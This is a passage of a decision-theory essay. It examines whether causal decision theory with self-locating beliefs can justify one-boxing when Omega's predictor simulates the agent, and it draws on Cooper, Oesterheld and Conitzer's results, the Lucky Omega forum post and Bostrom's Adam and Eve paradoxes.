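Suppose Omega runs one perfect simulation of a visit to each agent, then makes real visits to 10% of the agents whose simulations took one box. The opaque box is full at every visit, as before. A one-boxer gets one simulated visit and an average of 0.1 real ones. If each visit counts equally, a one-boxer that sees Omega has a 1/1.1 (about 0.91) chance of being the simulated agent.

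If the agent is the simulated one, one-boxing gives the real agent a 10% chance of $1,000,000, worth $100,000, and two-boxing keeps Omega away. If the agent is the real one, two-boxing gains $1,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is better by about 0.909 × $100,000 − 0.091 × $1,000, or roughly $90,800. It remains better as long as the agent has more than a 1 in 101 chance of being the simulated one.

The number of real visits an agent expects depends on how it expects to act, so each policy needs its own calculation.

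| What the agent expects to do | Real visits per simulation | Chance of being the simulated agent | One-boxing is better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | 0 | 1 | $100,100 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.05 | 0.952 | $95,238 |
| Take one box | 0.1 | 0.909 | $90,818 |

One-boxing is better in every row, so a CDT agent has a reason to change its mind if it starts out expecting to take both boxes, but not if it expects to take one.

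If an agent one-boxes with probability p, its policy has an ex ante value of 0.1p × ($1,001,000 − $1,000p), which increases with p at a rate of $100,100 − $200p. Multiplying each figure in the last column by the expected number of visits, simulated and real, gives this rate. Counting visits this way leads a CDT agent towards the policy with the highest ex ante value, even though the agent doesn't consider ex ante value.

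Omega doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it simulates 98% of agents and predicts the rest by coin toss, which makes it 99% accurate. A one-boxer has an average of 0.98 simulated visits and 0.099 real ones, so its chance of being the simulated agent is still about 0.91.

### What the argument assumes

For the agent to be inside the prediction, the simulation has to have experiences. If the simulation is only a calculation, an agent aware of standing in front of two boxes can infer that it is real, and CDT recommends taking both. But the agent doesn't have to be confident that simulations have experiences. If it weights simulated visits by the probability that they do, one-boxing is better as long as that probability is above about 1 in 1,000.

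The forecast must also come from a simulation detailed enough to pass for the agent. One of Aaronson's readers, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor needs to forecast only which box someone will take, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Another reader doubted that people, with their limited computing power, can base a decision on any part of their experience they like. Aaronson then clarified that the predictor must create another instance of the agent at least at the moment of choice. Wolfgang also pointed out that if Aaronson's argument became famous, a predictor could just check whether someone knew and accepted it. Those who did would then not be simulated, so they would do better to take both boxes.

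The simulated agent must care about the real agent's money, which Aaronson takes for granted. But a simulated agent will never spend that money, so if it cares only about what happens to itself, it has no more reason to get $1,000,000 for the real agent than for a stranger.

Finally, the figure of 0.91 depends on a rule for counting observers. The rule is controversial because of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters toss a coin to decide whether to wake a sleeper once or twice, and a drug erases her memory of any earlier awakening. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, she should still give each result of the toss a probability of one half. "Thirders" count expected awakenings, so they give the result with one awakening a probability of one third.

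Both rules support one-boxing in the visit-only case. Suppose Omega has already randomly chosen which 10% of agents are eligible. A halfer keeps the probability of being eligible at 0.1 and divides it equally between the simulated visit and the real one. The halfer's chance of being the simulated agent is then 0.95, and one-boxing is better by $49,950.

The rules can also lead to different choices. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, considers the standard problem with a predictor that tosses a coin and then either simulates the agent or fills the opaque box at random. It fills the box for 75% of one-boxers and 25% of two-boxers. Thirders say an agent facing the boxes has a one-third chance of being the simulation, while halfers say one-quarter. With the usual prizes, though, CDT recommends one-boxing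 under both rules.

Now suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. One-boxing is worth $750,000 ex ante and two-boxing $650,000. Under CDT, a thirder prefers one-boxing by about $66,700, but a halfer prefers two-boxing by $50,000. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when the environment depends on the agent only through exact copies of it, a thirder who follows CDT can always endorse the best ex ante policy. This is a reason to favor thirding if one already wants CDT to be compatible with that policy, but it isn't evidence that the agent is in the simulation.

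### Predictors that don't run simulations

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether CDT can reach the best ex ante policy when a forecast depends on the agent in more complicated ways, or when nobody runs a simulation. They suggest that if something is sure to act as the agent does, the agent might treat it like an exact copy of itself. They count a policy as acceptable under CDT if an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it.

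In their main example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by refusing to testify against the other. Theodora takes a drug that prevents new memories and has to decide twice. She counts as cooperating only if she refuses both times. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if neither does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 5 if only Theodora does.

Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave exactly this way if she simulated Dorothea three times at each awakening, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, so she has a 6/7 chance of being in a simulation.

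Dorothea's best ex ante policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19. CDT endorses this policy, but it also endorses never cooperating (worth 2.08) and cooperating about 36% of the time (worth 1.68), which is the worst policy available. At 36%, both acts look equally good to her, so she has no reason to change, although changing in either direction would improve her ex ante value.

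In MacAskill's bomb case, CDT could likewise endorse either of two policies if the predictor simulated the agent seeing a bomb in Left. An agent that expects to take Left almost never faces a real bomb, so when it sees one, it should conclude it is almost certainly in the simulation. Taking Left there keeps the bomb out of the real box. An agent that expects to take Right sees the bomb about as often in reality as in simulation, and won't risk burning to death to save $100. Neither agent has a reason to change its policy, though the one that takes Left still risks burning in the simulation if the predictor doesn't end it before the bomb goes off.

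Simulations can reproduce some forms of dependence only approximately. Suppose a predictor always fills a box for agents that decide by tossing a fair coin, but never for agents that are certain what they will do. It can't do this by sampling an agent's choices a fixed number of times, because a coin-tosser might make the same choice every time. Cooper and colleagues show that an exact model is possible only if the dependence is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If the dependence is merely continuous, models with more and more simulations can approximate it as closely as desired, and the best policies in these models approach the best policies in the original problem.

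An agent can also use a simpler model that is accurate only for small departures from the policy it expects to follow. In another version of the twins' problem, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random 20% of the time. Theodora cooperates at both awakenings with probability 0.8p + 0.1, so her probability of cooperating at each is the square root of that. No finite number of simulations reproduces a square root exactly, but one simulation per awakening captures the effect of a small change in Dorothea's policy. If Dorothea expects to follow her best policy, which is to cooperate with certainty, she has no reason to depart from it.

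The most general rule, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding, requires no simulations. The agent gives each part of the world whose behaviour varies with its policy a weight that reflects how that part would respond to a small change. It multiplies this weight by how often it expects that part to act, then treats the results as relative probabilities of being in each place. If the dependence is differentiable everywhere, CDT endorses exactly those policies at which the rate of change of ex ante value is zero or negative in the direction of every act. These always include the best ex ante policy, but they also include a policy like Dorothea's 36%, where the rate is zero because ex ante value is at its lowest.

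Suppose a 99% accurate Omega bases its forecasts on a questionnaire. If the forecast is given a weight of 1, a visited one-boxer has a 0.91 chance of "being" the forecast. But the rule also allows a weight of 2, which raises the chance to 0.95 and halves the influence the agent has if it is the forecast. CDT recommends one-boxing with either weight. Nothing about the questionnaire or the agent determines which weight is correct, so these probabilities are difficult to interpret as beliefs about where the agent is.

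This approach also differs from FDT, in which an agent evaluates its choice as if that choice determined both the forecast and the act. A CDT agent using self-locating beliefs thinks its choice affects only one of them. It doesn't know which, so it has to assign a probability to each.

### Where the approach fails

Cooper and colleagues describe a demon that poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. The best policy is never to drink. But a CDT agent that expects to follow this policy will drink, because it knows that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it gains 1 by drinking. If it is inside the demon's prediction, drinking might cause the demon to poison the wine, but this would do no harm because the real agent isn't going to drink it.

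No reasonable self-locating beliefs can prevent this. Cooper and colleagues prove it for any theory that gives the agent some chance of being the real agent when the real agent exists, and no chance of being in a situation that the agent's policy rules out. The problem arises because even the slightest chance of drinking changes the wine from safe to poisoned. A demon that relied on a limited number of simulations couldn't follow this rule, because it would miss a small enough chance.

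The approach can also fail if the real and simulated agents can't randomise separately. Suppose the seller of the two $1 boxes makes her forecast by simulating the buyer, and puts $3 in the box the simulation didn't take. If the two agents toss separate coins, buying a box at random gains 50 cents on average, and CDT endorses it. If they share a coin, the buyer always gets an empty box, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But an agent that might be the real one will still want whichever box it thinks the simulation was less likely to take.

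A causal theorist might also reject the standard that the approach tries to meet, because Cooper and colleagues calculate ex ante value as EDT would, by conditioning on the policy. If a predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA, one-boxing has the higher ex ante value, even though nothing the agent can do after birth would affect the forecast. A CDT agent would therefore refuse to commit to one-boxing at any point in its life. CDT would recommend one-boxing only if the agent gave some probability to being its own DNA test.

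The argument is therefore strongest when the predictor actually runs a simulation. A causal theorist can then accept one-boxing after a visit without changing theories, because the agent may be able to cause the visit.

### A match by luck

Omega simulates the agent to predict it, but two programs could also match by accident. In the *Lucky Omega Problem*, a forum post, a Programmer submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against X, a program that Omega draws at random from an enormous but finite set. The submitted program learns whether its code is identical to X's. X is always told that the two are identical, even when they aren't. The Programmer does best if X cooperates and the submitted program defects. Mutual cooperation is next best, followed by mutual defection, and the Programmer gets nothing if only the submitted program cooperates.

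The Programmer has submitted an Agent designed to work out the best answer to any problem, and the Agent receives "yes". Using CDT with self-locating beliefs, the Agent reasons that it is probably X, because X always receives "yes" and the submitted program almost never does. If it is X, cooperating helps the Programmer, so it cooperates. This assumes that the Agent isn't sure the Programmer submitted its program. If it were sure, it would expect both programs to receive "yes" whenever they match, and would give itself only a one-half chance of being X.

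UDT recommends defecting. Before the draw, the Programmer would have done best to submit a program that always defects, because Omega chooses X regardless of what the Programmer submits. According to the post, FDT recommends cooperating, although an FDT agent would agree that the Programmer should have submitted that program.

A commenter replies that the post confuses the probability distribution over all of Omega's possible draws with the distribution over only those draws in which X matches the Agent. If there is a match, X does whatever the Agent does, as though Omega had predicted the Agent perfectly, so the Programmer would want the Agent to cooperate. Over all possible draws, X's behaviour isn't correlated with the submitted program's, so the Programmer would want a program that defects even when it receives "yes".

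On this view, the theories differ only on which distribution the Agent should use. The commenter thinks intuition has to settle this and prefers updating, because the Agent has never known anything but "yes". But the commenter would probably pay in counterfactual mugging if a sufficiently difficult mathematical question replaced the coin. Another reader thinks UDT is right and sees nothing weird in its answer.

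According to the reply, the correlation arises because a submitted program receives "yes" only when Omega has drawn a match, and matching programs behave alike. Submitting a different program wouldn't make X any more likely to cooperate. In the visit-only case, by contrast, adopting a different policy changes how often Omega comes.

It also helps explain why this case need not contradict the results of Cooper and colleagues. If a policy is the Programmer's choice of what to submit, X doesn't depend on it. Their general rule can then assign zero probability to the Agent being X, and CDT recommends defecting, as UDT does. If a policy is instead what the Agent's code does wherever it runs, a matching X depends on it, and cooperating has the higher ex ante value. CDT and UDT disagree in the post because it bases self-locating beliefs on the code and ex ante value on the Programmer's choice.

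### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

An agent's resolve can seem to make an unlikely event probable even when there is no predictor. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines the rule that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers who will ever exist. He applies it to Adam and Eve, who know that they are the first two people and that they will have billions of descendants if they have a child.

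A serpent tells Eve that she needn't worry about becoming pregnant. If she has a child, she and Adam will be the first two of more than two billion people, and a randomly selected person would have less than a one in a billion chance of being one of those two. If she doesn't, they will be the only people who ever live. So even if the chance of pregnancy would ordinarily be one half, Eve should now think it almost impossible.

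Adam uses the same reasoning to avoid hunting. He and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, and they are certain to conceive if they try. The chance of such a deer is ordinarily 1 in 10,000. But if no deer comes, there will be at least two billion people, and the chance of Adam being one of the first two will be about one in a billion. The odds in favour of a deer are therefore about 0.0001 to 0.000000001, or 100,000 to 1. In another version, the couple resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top of a deck that Adam has already shuffled, so Eve seems able to choose the top card after the shuffle.

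Bostrom denies that Adam has any paranormal power, even though Adam seems to summon the deer by adopting a policy. An outside observer who knew the same facts about the world, but wasn't one of its people, would still put the chance of a deer at 1 in 10,000. Adam reaches a different answer because he also knows that he is one of the first two people. Given the rule, he can reason correctly and still expect the wrong outcome.

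Bostrom then asks what would have happened if Adam had made the resolution. Following David Lewis, he considers the possible world most like ours in its laws and its history up to that moment, but in which Adam makes the resolution. In that world, the deer are where they would have been anyway, and no law of nature links them to Adam's family plans, so almost certainly no wounded deer would have come.

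For Adam, the resolution is evidence that a deer will come but doesn't cause one to come, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain without causing it. When he learns that he has made the resolution, he gives a deer a high probability because he takes his place in history into account. The claim that a deer would come if he made the resolution is about the world, and it is false. Adam can't correct himself by adopting our view, because he doesn't know that we will exist. If he did, he would know that his scheme would fail, since we exist only if he has a child.

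In Bostrom's modern version, a powerful world government faces a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a probability of 90%. The government resolves to greatly increase the total number of humans if any burst occurs. Under Bostrom's rule, learning of this resolution lowers the probability of a burst, so a non-causal theory such as EDT recommends making it if the bursts would be bad enough. CDT doesn't recommend it if the resolution has no effect on the bursts. Bostrom adds that, under his rule, we should think it about as unlikely that anyone will ever carry out such a plan as that none of the bursts will occur.

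The rule that gave the simulated agent a probability of 0.91 doesn't lead Adam to expect a deer. It counts the expected number of observers in the agent's situation. For every 10,000 Adams who make the resolution, one sees a deer and 9,999 don't, so the probability remains 1 in 10,000. Their billions of descendants don't count because none of them is waiting outside the cave on the first morning. The simulation argument can therefore use self-locating beliefs without implying that Adam's resolution makes a deer more likely.

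Bostrom rejects this rule, the self-indication assumption, because it favours hypotheses simply for containing more observers. In *Observation Selection Theory*, he instead divides each observer's life into short "observer-moments" and allows each moment to compare itself with only some of the others. If Adam compares his present moment only with moments in a similar situation, being one of the first two people doesn't make a deer more likely to appear. But Bostrom thinks the comparison must include some moments that feel different. Otherwise, in a universe so large that any given experience happens to someone, our observations couldn't favour a theory on which most people see what we do over one on which only a deluded few see it.

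Bostrom's outside observer helps to separate these cases. If the observer watched 10,000 Adams make the resolution and another 10,000 not make it, they would expect about one wounded deer in each group. If they watched Omega assess 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers with perfect simulations, they would expect 100 visits to the one-boxers and none to the two-boxers. Adam's resolution and the deer are correlated only in the beliefs of someone who takes into account being one of the first two people. Anyone who counts Omega's visits would find them correlated with one-boxing, and these visits have an ordinary cause, since Omega responds to what the simulated agent did.
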